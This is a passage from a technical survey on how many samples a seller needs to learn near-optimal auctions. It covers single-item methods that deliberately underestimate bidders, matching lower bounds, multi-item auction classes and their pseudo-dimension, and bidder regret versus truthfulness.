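By the same count, a smaller class of auctions, with one reserve price per bidder, needs fewer samples. The logarithm of its growth rate is only n·ln(2N), so about n/ε² samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. But when bidders have different regular distributions, the best auction in this class guarantees only half the optimal revenue.

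In 2016, Devanur, Huang and Psomas reached n/ε³ by another route, which Guo and colleagues summarize. They round values so that each bidder has only about 1/ε possible values. Myerson's auction depends only on the ranking of the resulting n/ε virtual values and zero, so there are at most (n/ε + 1)! auctions to consider. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^160. The natural logarithm of this number is about 370, and it grows slightly faster than n/ε. As before, dividing this logarithm by ε² gives roughly n/ε³.

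Guo and colleagues argue that any proof of this type will probably need a factor of 1/ε³. To avoid the third factor of 1/ε, a proof would need a near-optimal set of auctions whose size is not exponential in 1/ε. That would roughly mean that a fixed number of distinct values per bidder is enough however small ε is, which seems implausible.

### Estimating virtual values

The seller could instead estimate each bidder's virtual value function, as in Cole and Roughgarden's proof, and skip the search over auctions. This is difficult because the virtual value v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) depends on the density f(v). Samples give a good estimate of 1 − F(v), the fraction of values above v, but not of the density at any single point.

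For example, suppose a bidder's value is uniform on [0,1]. The virtual value at 0.6 is then 0.6 − 0.4/1 = 0.2. Halving the density in a tiny interval around 0.6 would change the virtual value there to about −0.2, and doubling it would change it to about 0.4. If few or no samples fall in the interval, the seller can't tell these cases apart.

Cole and Roughgarden allow errors in the position of a virtual value as well as in its size. They show that, except at the very highest values, the estimated virtual value of a value that the bidder exceeds with probability q lies between the true virtual values at probabilities slightly above and slightly below q, give or take a small error. They then bound the revenue lost when an overestimate of one bidder's virtual value gives the item to the wrong bidder.

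According to Guo and colleagues, every earlier proof of this kind required a number of samples that grows faster than n. The best, by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, required about n²/ε² samples for bidders with the same distribution on [0,1]. This avoids the factor of 1/ε³ but adds a second factor of n.

### Underestimating the bidders on purpose

Guo and colleagues get both factors down, to about n/ε² for values in [0,1]. The seller's method is simple:

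1. For each bidder and each value v, compute q, the fraction of that bidder's samples that are above v.
2. Lower q by √(2q(1 − q)L/N) + 4L/N, where L = ln(2nN/δ), or set it to zero if the result would be negative.
3. Run Myerson's auction for the distributions with these lowered probabilities.

The amount subtracted is a safety margin for sampling error, derived from Bernstein's inequality. With ten bidders, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, L is about 15.2. A value that half the samples exceed then gets a probability of 0.466 instead of 0.5, and one that only 1% exceed gets a probability of zero. The method effectively ignores roughly the top 1.2% of each bidder's samples, so it needs no separate rule for outliers.

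The guarded empirical reserve also ignores the top samples, but how many it should ignore depends on the family of distributions. Guo and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with one buyer, whose value had a heavy-tailed regular distribution. As expected, plain empirical revenue maximization never converged to the optimum. A guard chosen for regular distributions got close to it with fewer than a thousand samples, while one chosen for values in [1,100] converged much more slowly. The new method performed almost exactly as well as the guard for regular distributions, without using any information about the family. It is also fast because it mostly sorts the samples, whereas Morgenstern and Roughgarden describe their learning algorithm as computationally inefficient.

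### Why underestimating is safe

One distribution dominates another if, for every value v, it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding v. With high probability, each bidder's true distribution dominates the lowered one, so the seller is designing an auction for bidders who tend to value the item somewhat less than the real bidders do.

Lowering the distribution is safe with one buyer. Any price earns at least as much from a buyer with a higher value, so the seller will earn at least the revenue calculated from the lowered distribution. With several bidders, higher values can reduce an auction's revenue. *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an auction that sells to Alice for $1 if her value is at least $1, and otherwise offers the item to Bob for $10. If Bob's value is $10, raising Alice's value from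 $0 to $1 reduces revenue from $10 to $1.

Devanur, Huang and Psomas proved that Myerson's auction avoids this problem on average. If the true distribution dominates the assumed one, the auction that is optimal for the assumed distribution earns at least as much from the true bidders as it would from the assumed ones. This property is called strong revenue monotonicity.

To see why it might hold, suppose that only one bidder is richer than the seller assumed. Fix the other bidders' values, and let w be the highest virtual value among them, or zero if they are all negative. The richer bidder wins if their value is at least p, the value at which their assumed virtual value reaches w. The seller gets p if this bidder wins and, by Myerson's theorem, w on average if they lose. A virtual value is never higher than the value itself, so p is at least w, and the seller earns at least as much when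 this bidder wins more often. The proof for several richer bidders takes more work.

The rest of the analysis uses a third distribution, which Guo and colleagues construct from the true one by subtracting a margin about twice as large. Call the true distribution D, the seller's lowered distribution E and the doubly lowered distribution D⁻. In the example with 10,000 samples, a value that a bidder truly exceeds with probability 0.5 has a probability of about 0.434 under D⁻. With probability at least 1 − δ, D dominates E and E dominates D⁻. Writing OPT for the optimal revenue under a distribution, this gives

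revenue of the seller's auction on D ≥ OPT(E) ≥ OPT(D⁻).

The first inequality is strong revenue monotonicity. The second needs only the weaker fact that the optimal revenue can't fall when bidders' values rise. The problem no longer involves the samples, because D⁻ depends only on D, n, N and δ. We still need to show that OPT(D⁻) is close to OPT(D).

### Distributions that are hard to tell apart give similar revenue

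Guo and colleagues compare D and D⁻ by asking how many samples it would take to tell them apart. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence a sample provides, on average, for one distribution over another. For each of the n bidders, D⁻ differs from D by an amount similar to the sampling error in N samples, so it takes around N samples to detect the difference. The bidders' valuations are independent, so the evidence from each bidder adds up, and it takes only about N/n valuation profiles to distinguish D from D⁻, ignoring logarithmic factors.

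About 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate the expected revenue of any fixed auction for values in [0,1] to within ε. If the auction's expected revenues under D and D⁻ differed by more than 2ε, we could use this estimate to tell which distribution the samples came from. But when N/n is well above 1/ε², that many samples can't distinguish D from D⁻, so the two revenues must be within 2ε of each other. This holds for the optimal auction for D, so OPT(D⁻) is within 2ε of OPT(D), and N of about n/ε² is enough.

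The proof only uses the fact that this test would work, so nobody has to run it. The argument also deals with one auction at a time, so the number of auctions the seller could have chosen doesn't matter. This avoids the third factor of 1/ε, which came from counting auctions.

The same reasoning covers the other families. In each case, the seller needs about n times as many samples as it takes to estimate the revenue of a single auction:

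- For values in [1,H], payments can be as high as H while the optimal revenue may be close to 1, so estimating revenue to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes about H/ε² samples.
- For regular distributions, capping values at about 8/ε times the optimal revenue costs at most a fraction ε/2 of it. Payments can then be about 1/ε times the optimal revenue, so the estimate takes about 1/ε³ samples.
- For MHR distributions, the cap can be as low as the optimal revenue times a multiple of log(1/ε), so about 1/ε² samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

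### The bounds

The table gives the upper bounds before and after the work of Guo and colleagues, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is multiplicative in the first three rows and additive in the last.

| Family | Earlier bound | New bound | New bound for n = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | n·ε^(−4) | n·ε^(−3) | 10,000 |
| MHR | n·ε^(−3) | n·ε^(−2) | 1,000 |
| Values in [1,H] | n·H·ε^(−3) | n·H·ε^(−2) | 1,000·H |
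| Values in [0,1], additive | n·ε^(−3) | n·ε^(−2) | 1,000 |

The last column compares the requirements, but a seller would need many more samples than it lists to have the proven guarantee. For regular distributions and for values in [0,1], the theorem includes an unspecified constant and a factor of ln(n/ε)·ln(n/(εδ)), which is about 35 when δ = 0.05. For values in [0,1], Chen and colleagues later reduced the logarithmic factor to ln(n/(εδ)), about 7.6.

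Guo and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match all four rows up to logarithmic factors. The matching bound for the MHR row, however, uses distributions on whole numbers. For continuous values, they show only that about n·ε^(−3/2) samples are necessary. At n = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is about 316, compared with the upper bound of 1,000. With one continuous MHR buyer, ε^(−3/2) is the correct rate, and they show that their method achieves it up to logarithmic factors. Their results don't settle whether the method can also match the lower bound for several such bidders.

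### Why fewer samples are not enough

The lower bounds come from applying the two-point method for one buyer to many bidders at once. One bidder has a known value and wins by default. Each of the other n − 1 bidders has one of two nearly identical distributions, and the seller has to work out which.

In the construction for values in [1,H] with H = 10, n = 10 and ε = 0.1, bidder 1's value is always 1. Each of the other nine bidders has a value of 1.09 with probability 98%, and otherwise a value of 5.5 or 10. One of those two values has probability 1.1% and the other 0.9%, and which is more likely can differ from bidder to bidder.

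A value of 1.09 has a virtual value of 1, so the seller gains nothing by choosing such a bidder over bidder 1. The seller must decide whether to sell to one of the nine at a bid of 5.5 or only at 10. Either sale gives up the 1 that bidder 1 would have paid. Ignoring the rare cases with two high bids, a price of 5.5 gains 4.5 × 2% = 0.09 per bidder. A price of 10 gains 9 × 1.1% = 0.099 if 10 is the more likely of the two values, and 9 × 0.9% = 0.081 if it isn't. A wrong choice costs 0.009. If the seller chose wrongly for all nine bidders, the total loss would be about 0.08, out of an optimal revenue of roughly 1.8.

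Only the high values help the seller choose, and a bidder has one with probability 2/(nH). As with one buyer, telling the two distributions apart takes on the order of 1/ε² of these values for each bidder, so the seller needs about nH/ε² samples. With far fewer, the seller is close to guessing and will be wrong about a constant fraction of the bidders.

For regular distributions, the two candidates differ only in the top ε/n of values. About εN/n of a bidder's N samples fall there, and the seller again needs on the order of 1/ε² of them, so N must be on the order of n/ε³. The number of samples grows with n because each bidder affects the outcome less often when there are more bidders. This makes the relevant values rarer in the samples, but the losses from all the bidders still add up to order ε.

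### Serving more than one bidder

Some sellers can serve several bidders at once. For example, a seller with k identical copies of an item can serve any k bidders who want one each. These are called single-parameter auctions because each bidder still has just one value, for being served. Myerson's solution still applies, and the seller chooses the feasible group with the highest total virtual value.

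Strong revenue monotonicity holds if the feasible groups form a matroid. In a matroid, any part of a feasible group is also feasible, and the seller can always add some member of a larger feasible group to a smaller one. Selling k copies satisfies both conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that among constraints that satisfy the first condition, only matroids guarantee strong revenue monotonicity.

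Their counterexample has three bidders, A, B and C. The seller can serve A alone, or B and C together or separately, but can't serve A along with either of the others. A's value is always 1/2. The seller believes that B and C each have a value of 1 with probability 0.1 and a value of 0.1 otherwise. The virtual values of B and C are then 1 and 0, so the optimal auction serves both whenever at least one of them reports 1. If only B reports 1, B pays 1 and C pays 0.1. If both report 1, each pays 0.1, because the other's report is enough to get both served. Under the seller's beliefs, expected revenue is about 0.6. If B and C in fact always have a value of 1, revenue is only 0.2.

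This failure occurs only when the true distribution is far from the seller's estimate. Chen and colleagues show that if the true distribution dominates the estimate and is close to it, the seller earns at least the predicted revenue minus ε, under any constraint, so Guo and colleagues' method still works. For values in [0,1] and an additive loss of ε, the method needs about nk/ε² samples if any part of a feasible group is also feasible, where k is the largest number of bidders the seller can serve. Matroids need the same number. If the constraints are arbitrary, such as having to serve everyone or no one, it needs about nk²/ε². Both bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors. With n = 10, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, they give about 5,000 and 25,000 samples.

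Chen and colleagues also show that a seller should still underestimate the distribution, because the seller can lose about √k times as much with an equally close estimate that may err in either direction.

### Truthfulness does not depend on the samples

Myerson's auction, like every other auction in this section, stays truthful even if the seller has the distributions wrong. A t-level auction with badly placed thresholds is still DSIC, and so is Myerson's auction for a distribution the seller has deliberately lowered. Every bidder's regret is exactly zero whatever the samples were, so the seller only has to estimate revenue.

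## Why are several items harder, and what can be learned by restricting the auction?

Myerson's formula gives the optimal auction of one item for any distribution of valuations, so a seller who learns the distribution well enough can design a nearly optimal auction. Nobody has found a comparable formula for several items, even with a single buyer. A seller can still learn a good auction from samples, but usually has to decide in advance what kind of auction to look for.

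### Two items and one buyer

Suppose a buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the buyer is additive, meaning that their value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items. Selling each item separately at its best price of 1/2 earns 1/4 per item on average, or 1/2 in total.

Selling the two items only as a pair earns more. A price b of at most 1 sells with probability 1 − b²/2. The best such price is about 0.816, which sells two times in three and earns 0.544 on average. The sum of two independent values is easier to predict than either value, because a high value for one item often offsets a low value for the other, so a single price can capture more of the buyer's total value.

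The optimal menu combines the two. It prices each item at 2/3 and the pair at (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862. Adding the second item therefore costs only 0.195. A buyer takes one item alone if they value it at 2/3 or more and the other at less than 0.195, which happens 13% of the time. About 54% of buyers take the pair and a third buy nothing, so

expected revenue ≈ 0.130 × 0.667 + 0.536 × 0.862 ≈ 0.549.

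*Selling Two Identical Objects* (2020) derives these prices in an equivalent problem and shows that no other truthful auction earns more.

### How complicated the optimum can be

Small changes to the distribution can change the form of the optimal auction. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (2016) shows that if both values are uniform on [1,2] instead, the seller should sell the two items only as a bundle.

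For other distributions, the optimal mechanism includes lotteries. *Mechanism Design via Optimal Transport* (2015) solves the case of two independent exponential values. If their means are 1 and 1/2, the optimal menu offers the buyer either the pair or, for less money, the item with mean 1/2 and a 50% chance of the other. The lottery earns some revenue from buyers who won't pay for the pair, and it is unattractive enough that those who will don't switch to it. With one item and one buyer, a seller never gains by offering lotteries.

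The optimal menu can even be infinite. *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (2014) proves this for two independent values with the simple density 2(1 − v) on [0,1]. *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017) explains why. The buyer's two values are a point on a plane, which can be divided into regions by the allocation the buyer gets. With a finite menu, the boundaries between regions are straight segments, because a buyer is indifferent between two options along a line. In the optimal auction, part of the boundary is a smooth curve, which takes infinitely many options to produce. Computing the optimum is also intractable in general, even if each item has only two possible values, according to *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026).

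Perhaps the strangest difference is that the seller may earn less when the buyer values the items more. *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (Teng and Wang, 2025) gives an example with a unit-demand buyer, who wants at most one item. The buyer values item A at 0.5, and item B at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The best prices are 0.5 for A and 1 for B. If ties go to the more expensive item, the buyer takes B when they value it at 1 and otherwise takes A, so the seller earns 0.75 on average. If one buyer in ten instead values A at 0.6, those buyers always take A, because they gain 0.1 from it and nothing from B. Average revenue falls to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, and no other auction does better.

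For additive buyers, the known losses are mostly tiny. *Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity* (2015) reports that the first examples, by Hart and Reny, had a loss of about 3% for two correlated values and one part in seven million for two independent, identically distributed values. But the loss can be arbitrarily large when values are correlated.

The best method for learning a single-item auction deliberately underestimates bidders' valuations. This is safe only if bidders with higher valuations never bring in less revenue than the seller calculated. With several items, higher valuations can reduce revenue, so the method needs a new justification.

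### Correlated values can require exponentially many samples

If a buyer's values for different items are correlated, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of items. Dughmi and colleagues prove this for one unit-demand buyer whose values are at most H.

The construction starts with a random buyer who likes a random third of the m items. The buyer values each of these at 2^z and the others at nothing, where z is a whole number between 1 and log₂ H and takes each value with probability about 2^(−z). Each possible z adds about 1 to the buyer's average value for a favourite item, so that average is about log₂ H. But no auction can earn more than 2 on average from such a buyer. For example, a price of 2^k sells with probability at most 2 · 2^(−k), so it earns at most 2 on average.

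Suppose we draw 2^(m/100) of these buyers and the true distribution is uniform over the resulting list. A seller who has the list can offer one lottery for each buyer on it. Each lottery gives a random item from the set its buyer likes and is priced at half of what it is worth to that buyer. Almost certainly, no two sets overlap by as much as half, so a lottery designed for someone else is worth less than half as much to a buyer as their own. Each buyer therefore chooses their own lottery, and the seller earns at least (log₂ H)/2.

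A seller without the list earns at most 3 from any auction that takes no more than 2^(m/400) bits to describe. A single auction chosen in advance almost certainly earns about as much from the list as from random buyers, which is at most 2, and there are too few short descriptions for any of them to be an exception. This also limits what the seller can learn from a small sample, because an auction computed from the sample can be described by listing the sampled valuations. With H = 2^20, or about a million, a seller with the list earns at least 10, compared with at most 3 for the seller without it.

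The bound is weak unless there are thousands of items, since 2^(m/400) is only 1,024 when m = 4,000. It also relies on the item values being correlated. If they are independent, m separate distributions describe the buyer completely, and Dughmi and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples is then enough, in principle, to get close to the unrestricted optimum.

For correlated values, their positive results concern auctions with short descriptions, which take few samples to learn. The simplest such auction charges the same price for every item. If the seller picks the best price from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to H, revenue is at least a fraction 1/(2·log₂ H) of the buyer's average value for their favourite item. The hard instance shows that auctions with short descriptions can't guarantee much more than that for every distribution. But if the buyer always ranks the options in the same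 known order, as when the options are increasing quantities of one good, a short menu, of polynomial length, comes within a fraction ε of the optimum for fixed H and ε.

### Simple auctions

A natural response to these results is to search only a limited class of auctions that are truthful by construction. Posted prices are the clearest case, because the buyer chooses from options whose prices were set beforehand and has no reason to choose anything but their favourite.

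*Learning Simple Auctions* (Morgenstern and Roughgarden, 2016) studies three classes of auction: a price for each item, a single price for the bundle of all items, and a second-price auction with a reserve price for each item. If several buyers face posted prices, they arrive in a fixed order and each chooses from the items that are left.

The pseudo-dimension of a class can be bounded by first counting the different patterns of purchases that the class can produce on a sample. Prices that lead to the same purchases can then be handled together, because revenue is a simple function of the prices once the purchases are fixed. For a single price on the full bundle, the pseudo-dimension is a constant. For item prices, it is about m if the buyers are additive and at most about m² for arbitrary valuations, up to logarithmic factors. Setting different prices for each of n buyers multiplies these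 bounds by about n. A polynomial number of samples is enough to find nearly the best auction in each class, whether or not the values are independent.

### Counting the pieces of the revenue function

*A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2017) gives a method for bounding the pseudo-dimension of these classes and many others. If d numbers, such as prices, specify an auction, then its revenue on a fixed valuation profile is a function of those numbers. In most of the auctions that economists study, this function is piecewise linear. If t hyperplanes can separate the linear pieces for every profile, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order d·log(dt).

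The proof counts regions of the d-dimensional parameter space. If the class shatters N profiles, each with a target revenue, the profiles together give Nt hyperplanes, which cut the space into regions where revenue is linear for every profile at once. Inside a region, the auctions that exactly meet a profile's target lie on one more hyperplane. After cutting along these as well, every auction in a given region meets the same targets and misses the same ones. Shattering requires 2^N patterns of met and missed targets, so there are at least 2^N regions. But the number of regions grows only like a power of Nt, with an exponent proportional to d, which is slower than 2^N. Solving for N gives the bound.

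Item prices for one additive buyer are an easy case. The buyer takes item j if its price p_j is at most its value v_j. With two items and values of 0.8 and 0.3, the lines p_1 = 0.8 and p_2 = 0.3 divide the possible prices into four rectangles. Revenue is p_1 + p_2 in one rectangle, p_1 in another, p_2 in a third, and zero in the fourth. With m items there are m prices and m hyperplanes, so the pseudo-dimension is at most of order m·log m.

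Revenue can also drop abruptly in this example, since raising p_1 from 0.80 to 0.81 loses the whole sale. Standard proofs in machine learning often assume that small changes in the parameters have small effects, so Balcan and colleagues count pieces instead.

If U is the most that any auction in the class can earn from one profile, the number of samples needed is about U²/ε² times the pseudo-dimension. For item prices that is about U²·m·log m/ε². When the item values are independent, the factor of m·log m disappears, because the total error is at most the sum of the errors on the individual items. Each item's error is proportional to the most that item can earn, and these maximums add up to U. A bound based on pseudo-dimension can't give this improvement, because the pseudo-dimension of item prices is at least m. For example, take m profiles, in each of which the buyer values a different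 item at 3 and the others at 0. The seller can choose separately for each profile whether revenue reaches a target of 1, by pricing that profile's item at 2 or 0.

### Affine maximisers

Posted prices ignore competition between bidders. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction is the standard multi-item auction that uses this competition. It chooses the allocation with the highest total value and charges each bidder the amount by which their presence reduces the others' total value. With one item, this is the second-price auction. VCG is DSIC but may earn little revenue.

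An affine maximiser auction adjusts VCG to raise revenue. The seller gives each bidder j a positive weight w_j and each possible allocation Q a boost λ(Q), and the auction chooses the allocation that maximizes

w_1·v_1(Q) + … + w_n·v_n(Q) + λ(Q).

Payments follow the VCG rule with the weights and boosts included, so the auction stays DSIC for any weights and boosts fixed in advance. Roberts proved in 1979 that affine maximisers would be the only DSIC auctions if bidders could have any valuations over the outcomes.

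This richness comes from the boosts, one for each of the (n+1)^m ways to give each of m items to one of n bidders or keep it. With two bidders and ten items, there are 59,049 boosts. The bound from counting pieces is exponential in m, as is the earlier bound in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design*. That paper also proves that uniform convergence can require exponentially many samples.

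An example with two items, A and B, and two bidders shows the idea behind that lower bound. In profile 1, bidder 1 wants only A and bidder 2 wants only B. In profile 2, they want the opposite. Each bidder always values the item they want at 1. Suppose the seller boosts every allocation by 0.9 except the one that gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2.

- In profile 1, the auction still chooses the unboosted allocation, because its total of 2 beats the next best, 1 + 0.9. If either bidder left, the auction could keep that bidder's item and collect the boost. Each bidder therefore pays 0.9, and revenue is 1.8.
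- In profile 2, the chosen allocation already has the boost. Nobody's presence costs the others anything, so revenue is zero.

With n bidders and m items, there are n^m − n such profiles. For any subset of them, the seller can choose boosts that earn at least 1.8 on each profile in the subset and nothing on the rest. Two bidders and 20 items give about a million profiles. Given a thousand samples, some auction in the class earns at least 1.8 on every sample but almost nothing on average.

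A seller may not need exponentially many samples to find a good affine maximiser. In the same example, a reserve price of 0.9 on each item earns 0.9 · m on every profile, or 18 with 20 items. That auction is also an affine maximiser, with a boost of 0.9 for each unsold item, and a seller who maximised revenue on the samples would prefer it to the overfitted one. The lower bound only rules out a guarantee that sample revenue is accurate for every auction in the class.

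Restricting the boosts reduces the number of samples needed. In a mixed bundling auction, the seller's only adjustment is to add the same boost c to every allocation in which one bidder gets all the items. The pseudo-dimension of this class of auctions is 2, however many bidders and items there are. Adding a reserve price for each of the m items gives m + 1 parameters. If the seller instead boosts only a short list of allocations, the number of samples needed grows with the length of the list.

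The table compares the classes, leaving out constants. In the last column, a factor of U²/ε² multiplies each entry.

| Class | Parameters | With m = 10, n = 2 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for the full bundle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One price per item, additive bidders | m | 10 | m·log m |
| Mixed bundling with item reserves | m + 1 | 11 | m·(m + log n) |
| A separate price for every bundle | 2^m − 1 | 1,023 | m·2^m |
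| Menu of 100 lotteries, one additive buyer | 100·(m + 1) | 1,100 | 100·m·log(100·m) |
| All affine maximisers | (n+1)^m + n | 59,051 | n·(n+1)^m·m·log n |

### Using independence between items

Most proofs that simple auctions earn a good share of the optimal revenue assume that item values are independent. Bounds based on pseudo-dimension hold for all distributions, including the hardest correlated ones, so they can far exceed the number of samples needed when values are independent. Cai and Daskalakis (2017), in *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples*, give the example of several additive bidders, where the best simple option is either to sell the items separately or to run a VCG auction with an entry fee for each bidder. The pseudo-dimension of the entry-fee auctions is exponential in the number of bidders, although Goldner and Karlin had shown that a single sample is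 enough to earn a constant fraction of the optimal revenue if the values are regular and independent.

Cai and Daskalakis avoid the problem by estimating the distribution of each bidder's value for each item separately. They show that, for posted prices with entry fees, small errors in these estimates don't add up to an enormous one, even though a bidder might buy any of 2^m bundles. If each estimated distribution function is off by at most ε everywhere, the probability that a bidder buys any particular bundle is off by at most about m·ε.

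From this they prove that a polynomial number of samples, in n and m, is enough to earn a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. The result covers additive and unit-demand bidders and many others, including bidders for whom each further item is worth less the more they already have. The values must be independent across items and either bounded or regular. Since the method needs only an estimate for each item, a seller who has never sold the items together can use data from separate sales, or even market research. (For bidders outside the additive and unit-demand cases, Cai and Daskalakis show that the samples contain enough information but don't always give a fast way to compute the auction.)

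Teng and Wang show that, for a unit-demand buyer with independent values in [0,1], about m/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to find nearly optimal item prices, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bounds were m²/ε², from pseudo-dimension, and m/ε⁴. With ten items and ε = 0.05, the three formulas give 4,000, 40,000 and 1.6 million samples.

Their upper bound shows that underestimating the buyer's values can still work. Revenue can fall when those values rise, as their example with items A and B shows, but they prove that, for any fixed prices, it can't fall by much if the true distribution is only slightly higher than the seller's estimate. They bound the loss by showing that a small rise in values can't greatly reduce the chance that the buyer picks any particular item.

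The lower bound resembles the one for several bidders and one item. Each item is worth 1 with probability 0.5/m, 0.5 with probability 1/m, and otherwise nothing. For some items, a probability of ε/m is moved from the value 1 to the value 0.5, so the seller should charge 0.5 for them. A wrong price loses revenue on the order of ε/m, and the seller has m items to price. Only about 1.5/m of the samples are informative about a given item, and the seller needs around 1/ε² informative samples for each item.

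If the seller can only make pricing queries, one item at a time, about m²/ε³ of them are enough. Teng and Wang conjecture that this is the best possible rate.

### Revenue that no number of samples recovers

More samples reduce the learning error but not the representation error, which is the revenue given up by restricting the class of auctions. In the example with two uniform values, a seller who uses only item prices will approach revenue of 0.5 but never reach 0.549.

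That gap is 9% of the optimum, or less than 1% if the seller offers only the pair. The gap is larger for some other distributions. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) proves that, for one additive buyer with independent values, the better of selling separately and selling only the full bundle earns at least 1/2.5 of the optimal revenue. The previous guarantees were 1/6 and then 1/5.2. The table gives the guaranteed shares for ten items.

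| What the seller offers | Independent values | Independent and identically distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Each item separately | 34% | 34% |
| Only the full bundle | 9% | 40% |
| The better of the two | 40% | 47% |

Giannakopoulos and Hahn also construct independent values for which the better of the two earns at most 1/2.19, or 46%, of the optimum. Teng and Wang report that item prices guarantee a third of the optimum for a unit-demand buyer with independent values. For a single buyer whose value for a bundle never exceeds the sum of its parts, the best guarantee Morgenstern and Roughgarden could cite in 2016 was much weaker, at 1/312 of the optimum. With correlated values there is no guarantee, because simple auctions can earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimum even with two items, according to *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022).

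Adding bidders can make up for the revenue lost by using a simple auction, even when more data can't. *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* proves that, for additive bidders with independent regular values, auctioning the full bundle to two bidders without a reserve price earns at least as much as the optimal auction earns from one. The seller needs a second bidder but no samples to run this auction.

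Otherwise, the seller can only close the gap with a richer class, which increases the learning error. Balcan and colleagues suggest ordering the classes from simple to complex and finding the best auction in each on the samples. The seller then subtracts each class's error bound from that auction's sample revenue and picks the auction with the highest result. More data lowers the error bounds, so the seller can move to richer classes as the sample grows.

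With one buyer, this can in principle reach the optimum, because every truthful auction is equivalent to a menu and the seller can keep adding options. With several bidders, each bidder in a DSIC auction still faces a menu, which may depend on the others' reports. But the menus must together ensure that two bidders never choose the same item, and nobody knows a general way to write down all the menus that do.

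## What is regret, and why is it measured in place of truthfulness?

In auction theory, regret is the most a bidder could have gained by misreporting their valuation. If a truthful bidder pays 0.4 for an item and could have won it for 0.1 by reporting a lower value, their regret is 0.3. In a truthful auction, every bidder's regret is zero, whatever the others bid. With several bidders and several items, designers often can't guarantee zero regret, so they try to keep it small.

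Regret means something else in online learning, where it compares a learner's choices over many rounds with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a seller offers prices to five buyers in turn, with values 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The best fixed price, 0.6, would have earned 1.8. If the seller kept changing the price and earned 1.5, the seller's regret is 0.3. In an auction, the regret is the bidder's, and it compares what the bidder gains in a single sale by telling the truth with what the best lie would gain. The two are easy to mix up. For example, *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Zhang, 2021) describes RegretNet, a neural network trained to keep bidders' regret low, as no-regret learning, which is a technique from online learning.

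### Ex post, expected and interim regret

Let u_i(v_i; b) be the utility of bidder i when their true valuation is v_i and the reports are b. As before, this is the value of what they receive minus what they pay. Write v_−i for the other bidders' valuations and v_i′ for a misreport. The ex post regret of bidder i at the valuation profile v is

regret_i(v) = max over v_i′ of u_i(v_i; (v_i′, v_−i)) − u_i(v_i; v).

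The bidder picks the best lie for this particular profile, as if they could see everyone else's report. Expected regret is the average over the distribution of profiles:

r_i = E[regret_i(v)].

Interim regret is the version that goes with BIC. The bidder knows their own valuation but only the distribution of the others', so a single lie has to do well on average:

interim_i(v_i) = max over v_i′ of E[u_i(v_i; (v_i′, v_−i)) − u_i(v_i; v)],

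where the average is over v_−i. An auction is BIC if this is zero for every bidder and every valuation.

Expected regret is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting if it could see the other reports, averaged over all bidders' valuations. Interim regret is the most the bidder could gain on average by choosing a misreport without seeing the other reports. A bidder who can see them does at least as well as one who can't, so interim regret, averaged over the bidder's own valuations, is never more than expected regret.

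Interim regret can be much less than expected regret. Take the earlier auction in which two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of it. This auction is BIC, so interim regret is zero. But a winner who had known the rival's report could have paid less by reporting just above it. Some losers could also have gained. For example, a truthful bidder with value 0.8 loses to a rival who reports 0.9, but a report of 0.91 would have won the item for about 0.45, a gain of nearly 0.35. Over all pairs of values, each bidder's expected regret is 1/8, which is large compared with the bidder's average payment of 1/6.

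Expected regret therefore counts gains that a bidder could make only by knowing the other bids. There are two reasons to use it anyway. First, as Lubin and Parkes (2012) point out in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, an auction that is only BIC is fragile because it depends on the designer having the right beliefs about the bidders. Second, machine learning usually minimizes an average of something that can be computed separately for each sample. Ex post regret can be computed this way, but interim regret can't, because evaluating even one lie requires averaging over the other bidders' possible bids. Dütting, Fischer and colleagues (2012) chose expected regret partly for this reason in *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers*.

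### Why not insist on truthfulness?

Truthfulness must hold for every valuation profile and every false report, and even a small auction can have many of both. Suppose two additive bidders compete for three items and each value can take only five levels. There are 5^6 = 15,625 profiles, and in each of them either bidder could submit any of 124 false reports, which makes nearly 3.9 million conditions. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, took 69 hours to solve this problem as a linear program. With ten levels, there would be about two billion conditions.

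Even then, the solution is truthful only for values on the grid. Rounding continuous values to the nearest grid point left bidders with an average regret of 0.019, and the auction sometimes charged them more than they valued their items.

Testing an auction on samples can't establish truthfulness either. If bidders can gain by lying in one profile out of 10,000, a test on 1,000 sampled profiles has a 90% chance of missing it. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) develops methods for estimating how far an auction is from truthful. It leaves out dominant-strategy truthfulness because that is a worst-case property that doesn't depend on the distribution, so it can't be measured with samples from the distribution.

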